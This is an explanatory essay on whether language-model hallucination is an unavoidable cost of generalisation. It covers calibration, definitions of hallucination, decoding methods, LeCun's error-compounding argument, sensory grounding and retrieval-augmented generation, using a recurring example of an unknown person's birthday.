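# Is hallucination the price of generalisation in language models?

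## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. Developers fit the program to a very large collection of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents and hold conversations that don't appear in that collection. It also produces false statements, called hallucinations, in the same style as its true ones. Researchers disagree about whether developers could eliminate hallucinations without making the model worse in other ways, partly because they use one word for several different claims.

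One case illustrates most of the distinctions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses the name Colin Merivale in an example of a wrong birthday. Suppose Merivale is a real person and a user asks a model for his birthday. Suppose also that the model's training text never mentioned him, so it has no information from which to work out the date.

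### From prediction to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it and repeats the step. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" should get most of the probability. After "Colin Merivale was born on", a good model gives nearly all of the probability to dates, because dates follow "was born on" in ordinary writing, whoever the person is.

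In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its predictions) until it predicts the collected text well. Their usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss. For a model $\hat{p}$ and text $x$ drawn from a distribution $p$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log \hat{p}(x)].$$

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually appeared, averaged over the text. It is low when the model usually gave those words high probabilities. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 for that word, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

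Strangers' birthdays are an example, assuming for simplicity that all 365 dates are equally common and that names give no clue to them. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has an average loss of about 5.9. A model that puts 90 per cent on one date and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of about 8.2. Training therefore favours the even spread, which gives the lowest loss possible without information about Merivale. But a birthday drawn for him from that spread is wrong 364 times in 365.

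The even spread is also calibrated. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. If a classifier is 80 per cent confident on each of a set of images, it should be right on 80 per cent of them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If a model were right only 60 per cent of the time on questions where its confidence was 70 per cent, shifting some probability away from its preferred answers would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. To test this, they drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models fresh from pretraining were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration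 was not reliable in models with further training or in models that wrote out their reasoning first.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, makes a poor assistant. Given the question about Merivale, it may continue with more trivia questions, because lists of questions also appear in text. Post-training, which is later training on instructions, preferences or rewards, teaches it to reply. Developers can also use this stage to teach abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or leaving a claim out instead of guessing. Abstention is harder to teach than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released assistant, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

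### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the given source does not support. This definition excludes gibberish, which isn't plausible, and fiction that a user requested, which isn't presented as fact. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one. An *extrinsic* hallucination contradicts facts about the world, such as an invented date for Merivale. If the user had pasted in Merivale's obituary and the model had still given the wrong date, the error would be intrinsic.

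The terms were first used more narrowly. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence machine summaries of 500 BBC articles. They counted anything the article did not support as a hallucination, and called it extrinsic if the summariser had added it from outside the article, whether or not it was true. For example, one system added the correct year, 2016, to its summary of an article about a London mayoral race, though the article did not give the year. More than 70 per cent of summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The summaries in their worked example were all fluent.

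When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to be faithful to, and the standard moved towards truth about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore separates "factuality" errors from "faithfulness" errors. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this shift. They want to define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and treat factuality as a separate topic. On their account, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics host when asked after the Paris games, although the answer is wrong. A correct guess at Merivale's birthday, however, has no more support in the training data than a wrong one.

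A model that remembered its training text perfectly and abstained on everything else could meet a standard set by that text, but might not meet one set by the truth about the world, which keeps changing after training stops. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask test designers to state the test's "reference world", how much of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher would call that a hallucination, but a researcher in open-domain question answering would not.

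Their companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), builds small artificial worlds in which the right answer is determined by how each world is built. The strongest models made few errors about what they had directly observed, but still made errors about what they had to remember or work out.

### Why never erring is easy

A program that only had to avoid falsehood would be easy to write. Kalai and colleagues list several that never err, and the Merivale question shows what is lost with each one.

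| Program | Output when asked for Merivale's birthday | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "I don't know" | "I don't know" | All coverage |
| Repeats passages from error-free training text | A true passage about something else | Replies to the question, and any new sentence |
| Question-answer table with a calculator, otherwise "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Coverage beyond the table and arithmetic, and free prose |
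| Base model | A date, almost always wrong | Truth about facts absent from its training text |

Generalisation means giving correct output for inputs that were not in the training data. The calculator does this when it correctly answers sums that nobody listed for it, and it produces no falsehoods because addition follows a rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, uses photographs of pets to contrast learnable patterns with arbitrary facts. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was. Merivale's birthday is likewise an arbitrary fact that no pattern predicts, so a model has to see it to get it right.

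In the Merivale case, though, the model does generalise the sentence form "[name] was born on [date]". It applies the form correctly to names it has never processed, and the result is a grammatical, idiomatic and false sentence. This is a reason to suspect that a model cannot generalise without hallucinating, but a model could in principle learn the form and also learn when not to use it.

A language model could in principle combine truth, fluency, generalisation and coverage. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no errors. Such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data. The question is therefore whether a system with finite data and finite memory can combine all four and, if not, which of them must be compromised.

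Fluency and coverage are easy to confuse. Fluent text is grammatical, coherent and natural, while coverage is the share of questions a model answers. A model that says "I have no information about Colin Merivale's birthday" loses coverage but not fluency, because the sentence is as fluent as any invented date. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much coverage can differ between fluent models. Its model o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong, which is about half the coverage with almost as many correct answers.

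The same figures show why a hallucination rate needs a stated denominator. The error rate dropped from 75 to 26 per cent of all questions, but only from about 76 to about 54 per cent of the questions each model attempted.

Lost coverage still matters. Abstention adds no knowledge, as Bang and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues give the example of a software agent that cannot find the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent reports that it is unsure, it avoids a false statement, but the form remains unsent. A stronger claim is that removing hallucinations damages the prose itself. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told Scientific American in 2024 (*AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*) that uncalibrated models might write formulaically and repeat words and phrases more than people do. This would reduce fluency and perhaps breadth, the range of valid outputs a generator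 can produce. Evidence that abstaining models answer fewer questions does not establish either effect.

### Four meanings of "inherent"

People who call hallucination inherent, or inevitable, may have any of four claims in mind.

One claim is that every model errs on some input. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues for this using a variant of Cantor's diagonal argument. No language model can learn every computable function, so each gets some solvable problem wrong. Because the result applies to all models alike, it has little bearing on the question of Merivale's birthday, which a one-line lookup table could answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why particular fabrications happen. He added that models also fail on simple requests.

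Kalai and colleagues make a different claim, about the statistics of training. A base model that fits ordinary text well has to spread probability over dates for people it has no information about, and they derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts from this. They limit the conclusion to base models. It doesn't apply to a question-answer table, which isn't fitted to the distribution of text.

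Limited capacity could force errors even about people who appear in the training text. Suppose Merivale's obituary was there after all, among billions of other documents, but the model can store only part of what it was trained on. It might then state a wrong date confidently instead of abstaining. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that, for an idealised memory of random facts, the most efficient use of limited storage is to give some false statements the same high confidence as the true ones, even when the data are perfect and the model can abstain.

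The remaining claim is that grading encourages guessing. On a test that awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a random date for Merivale has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none, so developers who optimise for such tests end up rewarding guesses. Errors of this kind come from the way the tests are scored, which people can change.

The claims call for different remedies. New scoring rules would not increase how much a model can store, and a model with more storage would still lack the birthday of a man who never appears in its training text.

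Much public argument ignores these differences. heise's *OpenAI Paper*, a German news report on the work of Kalai and colleagues, carried the headline "Hallucinations apparently unavoidable". OpenAI says the same work corrects the misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain. Both claims are fair if the headline is applied to base models and OpenAI's claim to an assistant that is free to decline. A library guide from Illinois Tech, an American university, tells students that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable" without specifying in which sense.

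### By-product or fault

Some people see hallucination as a necessary by-product of what makes language models useful. Kambhampati holds that developers built the models to generate, and that there is "no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated". Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI company Vectara, mainly attributes hallucination to compression. He argues that fluency takes far more text than a model can store, and that the model fills the gaps with inventions. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) described hallucinations as "a foundational feature" and reported that some researchers expect they will never be fully fixed. People who hold this view tend to recommend outside checks, such as human reviewers or programs that verify each claim.

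On the opposing view, hallucination is a correctable fault. OpenAI concedes that no model will answer every question correctly, since some questions have no available answer, but denies that the model must therefore answer falsely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the joint paper, Vempala (2025) proposed eliminating hallucinations by scoring correct answers at plus one, expressions of uncertainty at zero and errors below zero. Two years earlier, he had argued that any calibrated model will hallucinate. The two statements are consistent if post-training can give up the base model's calibration in exchange for well-placed abstention, and if the formulaic prose he warned of turns out to be a minor drawback.

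*HalluWorld* still counted hallucinations as an unresolved problem in the strongest models of 2026. Their persistence does not settle the question, because we would expect it equally from a necessary by-product of generalisation and from a fault that most tests continue to reward.

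## Is next-word prediction to blame? (from 2017)

Researchers worried about fluent but false text before chatbots were common. In 2017, the systems they studied only had to describe data they were given, so missing knowledge could not explain the errors. Researchers suspected the method, which was to write one word at a time based on what usually comes next. Critics have since blamed different parts of this method: how the software chooses among probable words, the fixed order in which it writes, and training on text alone.

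### Wrong scores in good prose

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, collected about 4,900 professionally written reports of NBA basketball games and the score tables for those games. They trained neural networks to write the report from the table. They also built a program that extracted claims from a report, such as "Miami Heat, 95 points", and checked each one against the table.

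All the networks could copy figures directly from the table, but only 47 per cent of the claims extracted from the weakest network's reports matched the table, and the best network reached 71 per cent. One report said that the Houston Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets and won in front of their home crowd, although its opening sentence said they lost in Salt Lake City. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the network mentioned the home crowd because the phrase was likely in a basketball report.

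They also wrote a simple template program, which put names and figures from the table into fixed sentences. Its claims matched the table 99 per cent of the time. On BLEU, a standard score that counts overlaps with the wording of a human-written text, it came last with about 7 points, against 14 for the best network. Researchers who relied on BLEU would have picked the less accurate system. But the 99 per cent figure overstates the template's accuracy. It ended every report with the claim that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks, whichever teams were involved, and the checking program missed this because the tables don't cover future games.

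The exact percentages call for some caution, because Wiseman and colleagues later corrected a bug in their dataset, and *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports another bug in the code that computed the scores. That paper still treats the template as the gold standard for accuracy.

Research on summarisation suggested that the training examples were a further cause. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material about as often in summaries written by people (77 per cent) as in those from the four systems they tested (73 to 79 per cent). The human summaries were the introductory sentences of BBC articles, where journalists often put true background that the rest of the article does not repeat. A network that imitates these sentences learns to add background without having the journalist's knowledge. The systems misrepresented what the article did contain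 more often than people did, in 17 to 20 per cent of summaries compared with 7 per cent.

Systems that stay close to the source make fewer such errors. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found that summarisers trained to reuse sentences from the article were significantly more faithful than summarisers trained on the BBC data, which calls for rewording. Two of the BBC-trained systems made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Generalising seems to have made the summaries less faithful, but the comparison can't isolate that effect, because the BBC data also teaches systems to add information that isn't in the article.

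### How software picks the words

A language model supplies only probabilities, and a separate decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and looks for a continuation that is probable as a whole. Pure sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability.

Temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The model gives every token $i$ a score $u_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with

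$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}.$$

Sampling at $T = 1$ uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text is usually dull and often stuck in a loop. They had GPT-2 Large, a language model from OpenAI, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 74 per cent of the continuations ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.3 per cent of human texts. Each repetition of a phrase made further repetition more probable.

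Human text was much less predictable than greedy text, which is produced by always choosing the model's most probable next word. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, is higher for more surprising text. It was 12.4 for human text and 1.5 for greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep departing from the most predictable word.

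Pure sampling had the opposite fault. Its perplexity was 22.7, and one continuation had Bolivian cattle saying "Lunch, marge." At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are unsuitable. Each has a tiny probability, but if those probabilities add up to 1 per cent at each step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one unsuitable token.

Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling. At each step the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$, such as 0.95. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws the next token from the set. After "The capital of France is" the set might contain only "Paris", while after "She bought a" it might contain hundreds of nouns. At $p = 0.95$ the perplexity was 13.1 and only 0.4 per cent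 of texts ended in a loop, both close to the human figures.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that such truncation, which discards tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. This means that somebody might have written that word there. The guarantee helps prevent gibberish, but it doesn't rule out a false date, because somebody might have written that too.

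### Trading variety for accuracy

The randomness that makes text varied can also make it false. Barack Obama was born in 1961, so if the software happens to draw "1962" as the year, that single token makes the sentence false. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They had models continue thousands of prompts and counted how many of the names, dates and other named entities in the continuations were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

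They also proposed a compromise, factual-nucleus sampling. Their reasoning was that almost any opening of a sentence can still lead to a true statement, while its later words have fewer ways of being right. The software therefore makes the nucleus smaller as the sentence proceeds. For the $t$-th token of a sentence it uses

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks and $\omega$ is a floor. With $p = \lambda = 0.9$ and a floor of 0.3, the value starts at 0.9, is about 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

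The table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and factually correct prompts. Diversity is the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding method | Named-entity error | Diversity | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
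| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Here greater accuracy came with less variety and more repetition, more than with a loss of fluency. Lee and colleagues found that the perplexity of factual-nucleus text was no worse than that of ordinary nucleus sampling. Some of the lost variety may have been unnecessary. A sample of Wikipedia articles had a diversity of 0.77, so the setting with a floor of 0.7 matched the diversity of an encyclopaedia while making fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling.

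Greedy decoding, which removes the randomness altogether, still left a model of 530 billion parameters with a named-entity error of 21 per cent. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes books similar to those of the real author, Nicholas Sparks. Lee and colleagues traced such mix-ups partly to the way developers cut up training text. A model learns little from a sentence like "He previously served as a U.S. senator" when the text that identifies "he" has been cut away. They put the article's title in front of every Wikipedia sentence and trained the models only on the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to be. With ordinary nucleus sampling, this reduced the largest model's error from 33 to 18 per cent, a larger reduction than switching to greedy decoding, although diversity dropped from 0.90 to 0.68.

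The measure is rough, since it counts a true name as an error if the Wikipedia article omits it. Its scores agreed well with fact-checking by one of the researchers (correlation of -0.77) but less well with a majority vote that included two paid annotators (-0.46).

None of these decoding methods helps with Colin Merivale, whose birthday is not in the model's training data. If the model gives all 365 dates the same score, changing the temperature has no effect, because dividing equal scores by the same number leaves them equal. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 still keeps 329 of the dates. Greedy decoding picks one of the tied dates, and over many such people it is wrong 364 times in 365, as often as pure sampling.

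Suppose instead that the model assigns 90 per cent probability to a person's correct birthday. Pure sampling then gets it wrong one time in ten, and greedy decoding always gets it right. Greedy decoding can therefore remove errors that arise when the most likely answer is correct but sampling picks another, but it can't supply a missing fact. When the fact is missing, greedy decoding may even do some harm, because it repeats one date every time. Repeated sampling produces many dates, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and an observant user would see that they are unreliable.

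### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks at New York University, has a broader objection, which applies to any decoding method. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the tokens before it, including their own. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called such models "doomed". He supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

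$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.01$ this is 37 per cent at 100 tokens and 0.7 per cent at 500. For $e = 0.001$, the same decay takes about ten times as many tokens. LeCun described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he conceded that training can reduce $e$, but argued that a solution would have to make models non-autoregressive "while preserving their fluency".

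The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is over its assumptions. One version of LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview.

Independence matters less than it may seem. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ puts every correct answer out of reach, given that one was still within reach before it. Then

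$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

holds exactly, whether or not the errors are independent. The product goes to zero if the $e_t$ stay above some fixed level, but it can settle at a positive value if they shrink quickly enough as the text goes on. LeCun's conclusion therefore needs a steady supply of fatal errors. Whether an error is fatal depends on what the model may write next. If it can write "that's wrong, let me redo it", a false intermediate step doesn't put the correct answer out of reach.

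The writer Gwern made this point in a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. A model that works through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, turned this objection into a testable alternative, in which a process moves between being on track and off track and has some chance of recovering at every step. If the chance of slipping is $e$ and the chance of recovering is $r$, the long-run probability of being on track is $r/(r+e)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, this is 83 per cent, whether the text is 500 or 5,000 tokens long. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to systems that work with an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but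 the post contains no results.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, provide better evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model's solutions grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to stop and re-examine its earlier steps. Its accuracy on a set of American mathematics competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. If $e$ were constant and the model could not recover from errors, solutions of that length would almost never have been right. The model remained autoregressive, so a major redesign was not necessary for this kind of problem.

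Models don't always recover, however. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models questions that they tended to answer immediately and wrongly, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models then supported their wrong answers with false explanations. When asked about those explanations separately, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own false claims, so it had apparently made them because they fitted an answer it had already given. Errors compound here much as LeCun describes, but a model may avoid this by working through the problem before it answers.

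Papers from 2026 still build on the pessimistic assumption. According to *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a model cannot roll back an early error, and the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its formal treatment that later tokens never bring a text closer to the reference answer. That is reasonable for a biography published without revision, since a false second sentence stays false whatever follows. It is a poor fit for a worked solution marked only on its final answer, because later steps can correct an earlier mistake.

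An optimistic reply has a gap of its own. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, carry most of the risk. If a text of $n$ tokens has $k$ key tokens, they estimate

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

with $e_{\text{non}}$ close to zero. They cite a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens depended on distant context. But if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length, and the decay is still exponential. Moving the same errors onto fewer tokens doesn't help either. An average error rate of 1 per cent, carried entirely by 9 per cent of the tokens, gives a 500-token text a 0.5 per cent chance of being correct, slightly worse than LeCun's figure.

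The slower decay that Arbuzov and colleagues predict depends on their hypothesis that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing. That may hold for an argument that depends on a few decisions, but it fails for a list of strangers' birthdays, because every new name needs another fact. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one test.

They do point to a useful difference between errors in reasoning and gaps in knowledge. Self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. It works because reasoning errors vary from one attempt to the next, while correct solutions reach the same answer. It doesn't fill gaps in knowledge, so taking the most common of the dates a model proposes for Merivale adds no information.

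Length can also cause errors that compounding does not explain. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the probabilities that two small GPT-2 models gave to sentences with the sentences' true probabilities. The error grew faster with sentence length than the average error per token would predict. Longer sentences tend to be rarer, and the models were worse at rare sentences. The paper measured probabilities, not truth, but it suggests that some errors people blame on accumulation come from what the model learned in training.

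### A fault in training that looks like a fault in writing

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, point out that "next-token prediction" refers to two procedures. One is autoregressive inference, in which the model generates each token of its answer from its own earlier tokens. The other is teacher forcing, the usual form of training, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer given the correct tokens before it. LeCun's argument is about inference. He assumes that training has produced a predictor that is accurate at each step, but Bachmann and Nagarajan show that training can fail to produce one.

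Their test was a small route-finding puzzle in which several arms, each a chain of numbered points, extend from a hub. The model receives the list of connections in scrambled order, along with the hub and a destination at the end of one arm, and has to write out the route. Only the first step from the hub is difficult, because the model has to work out which arm ends at the destination. After that, each point has only one onward connection, which the model can look up.

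Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning to plan. When it practises predicting the third point, it can already see the correct second point, so a simple lookup is enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that once the model can predict the later points this way, training gives it too little signal to learn the first choice, which does require planning. In use, the model picks an arm more or less at random and follows it without error, so with five arms it reaches the right place about one time in five.

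The resulting error resembles a hallucination. Every connection in the route exists, and only the claim that it leads to the destination is false. The model made its only mistake at the first decision, though someone who saw only the output might blame accumulating errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that models could learn the puzzle if they trained on the route written backwards, where each step is easy to look up. In some settings, hiding the correct earlier points during training was enough, so that the model had to predict the whole route at once. The trained models could still write one token at a time, so the training caused the original failure.

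The experiment used small models on an artificial task, and it doesn't establish how many everyday hallucinations have this cause. It does show that a model can give avoidable false answers even when it has all the information it needs. But a model that composed its whole answer at once would still have to get Merivale's birthday from somewhere. The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derive doesn't depend on next-word prediction either.

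### Words without a world

LeCun presented his compounding argument at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, a link between words and what people see, hear and touch. An earlier version of the question appears in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, and proposed that they get it from the ability to pick out objects through the senses.

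Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation because it never receives what speakers intend. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot give useful advice because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

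Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) by rejecting the definition. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. People can understand "postulate" or "justice" without an object to point at, and a model could learn many such relations from text.

Another reply is that text contains information about the world that produced it, and that a good enough predictor will recover some of it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment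 counts against the view that a next-token predictor can learn only which symbols tend to follow which, though Bender and Koller could answer that a board position is still a formal object and that the network has no access to what a game is for.

The argument about meaning does little to predict which statements will be false, whoever is right. If the octopus understands nothing, it understands neither its true messages nor its false ones. A database of birth records returns correct birthdays without any senses, and a person with excellent eyesight who has never heard of Merivale does not know his birthday. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than a language model receives as text, but that data does not include Merivale's date of birth either. The person's advantage over the model is the ability to notice that they don't know and say so,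 which is separate from grounding.

Grounding should matter more for claims about how physical things behave. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because text often pairs it with short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In their test of 500 everyday choices with similar traps, DeepSeek's model was wrong 36.4 per cent of the time, Claude 16.2, GPT 8.8 and Gemini 3.6.

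A defender of grounding can take the car wash as evidence that these models lack a working picture of the world. The tenfold spread is harder to reconcile with the idea that text prediction makes them all fail alike. Hu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a frequent association overrides the rarer one the question calls for. They found similar errors in tasks that did not involve physical experience. When models had to decide which of two scientists fitted a description, they often chose the wrong one, even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent across the models tested.

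If lack of sensory input caused false statements, models that process pictures should make fewer of them, at least about the pictures, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues found captions that mentioned objects absent from the photograph, often because such objects were common in similar captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues found that newer systems still tended to report absent objects that appeared frequently in their training data or alongside the objects shown. In both studies, patterns learned from text overrode what the image showed. The *HalluWorld* results on direct observation suggest that newer models may do better, but that part of the test required neither memory nor inference.

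LeCun could fairly reply that attaching a camera to a text predictor does not test his proposal. Brown University (2026) reported that he wants systems that learn from video, audio and other sensor data to predict how an action will change the world, and that plan with those predictions. Such a system might simulate the walk to the car wash, find that it would arrive without the car, and change its answer. It could not work out a stranger's birthday by simulation, so it would need either a record to consult or a reason to decline to answer.

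## Moving facts out of the model (from 2020)

A newspaper may have Colin Merivale's obituary online even if no model has trained on it. Retrieval augmentation fetches such documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model with the question. The model then doesn't need to have stored the date, but the search has to find the right page and the model has to extract the date correctly. If hallucinations came only from missing facts, good retrieval would remove nearly all of them without affecting fluency or generalisation.

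### From question to passage to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network then embedded each passage $z$, meaning it converted the passage into a vector $d(z)$, a list of numbers that represents its content. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

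When a question $x$ comes in, a second network converts it into a vector $q(x)$ of the same length. Search software looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with $q(x)$, which measures how well two vectors match, and keeps the top few. Each passage it keeps gets a weight:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^\top q(x)\big).$$

Next comes conditioning. A language model reads the question together with one passage and assigns probabilities to possible answers, and it repeats this for each passage. The last step, marginalisation, averages the results using the weights. For an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

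$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the search returns two passages for Merivale. His obituary has a weight of 0.7 and gives his birthday as 12 May. A page about a cricketer of the same name has a weight of 0.3 and gives 3 August. If the model always copies the date from the passage it reads, the system assigns a probability of 70 per cent to 12 May and 30 per cent to 3 August.

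Lewis and colleagues also built a version that averages at every token instead of once per answer:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}).$$

This version can draw on several passages in one sentence, which helped it write quiz questions. In Merivale's case, however, it can take the day from the obituary (0.7) and the month from the cricketer's page (0.3). That gives "12 August" a probability of 21 per cent, although neither passage contains that date.

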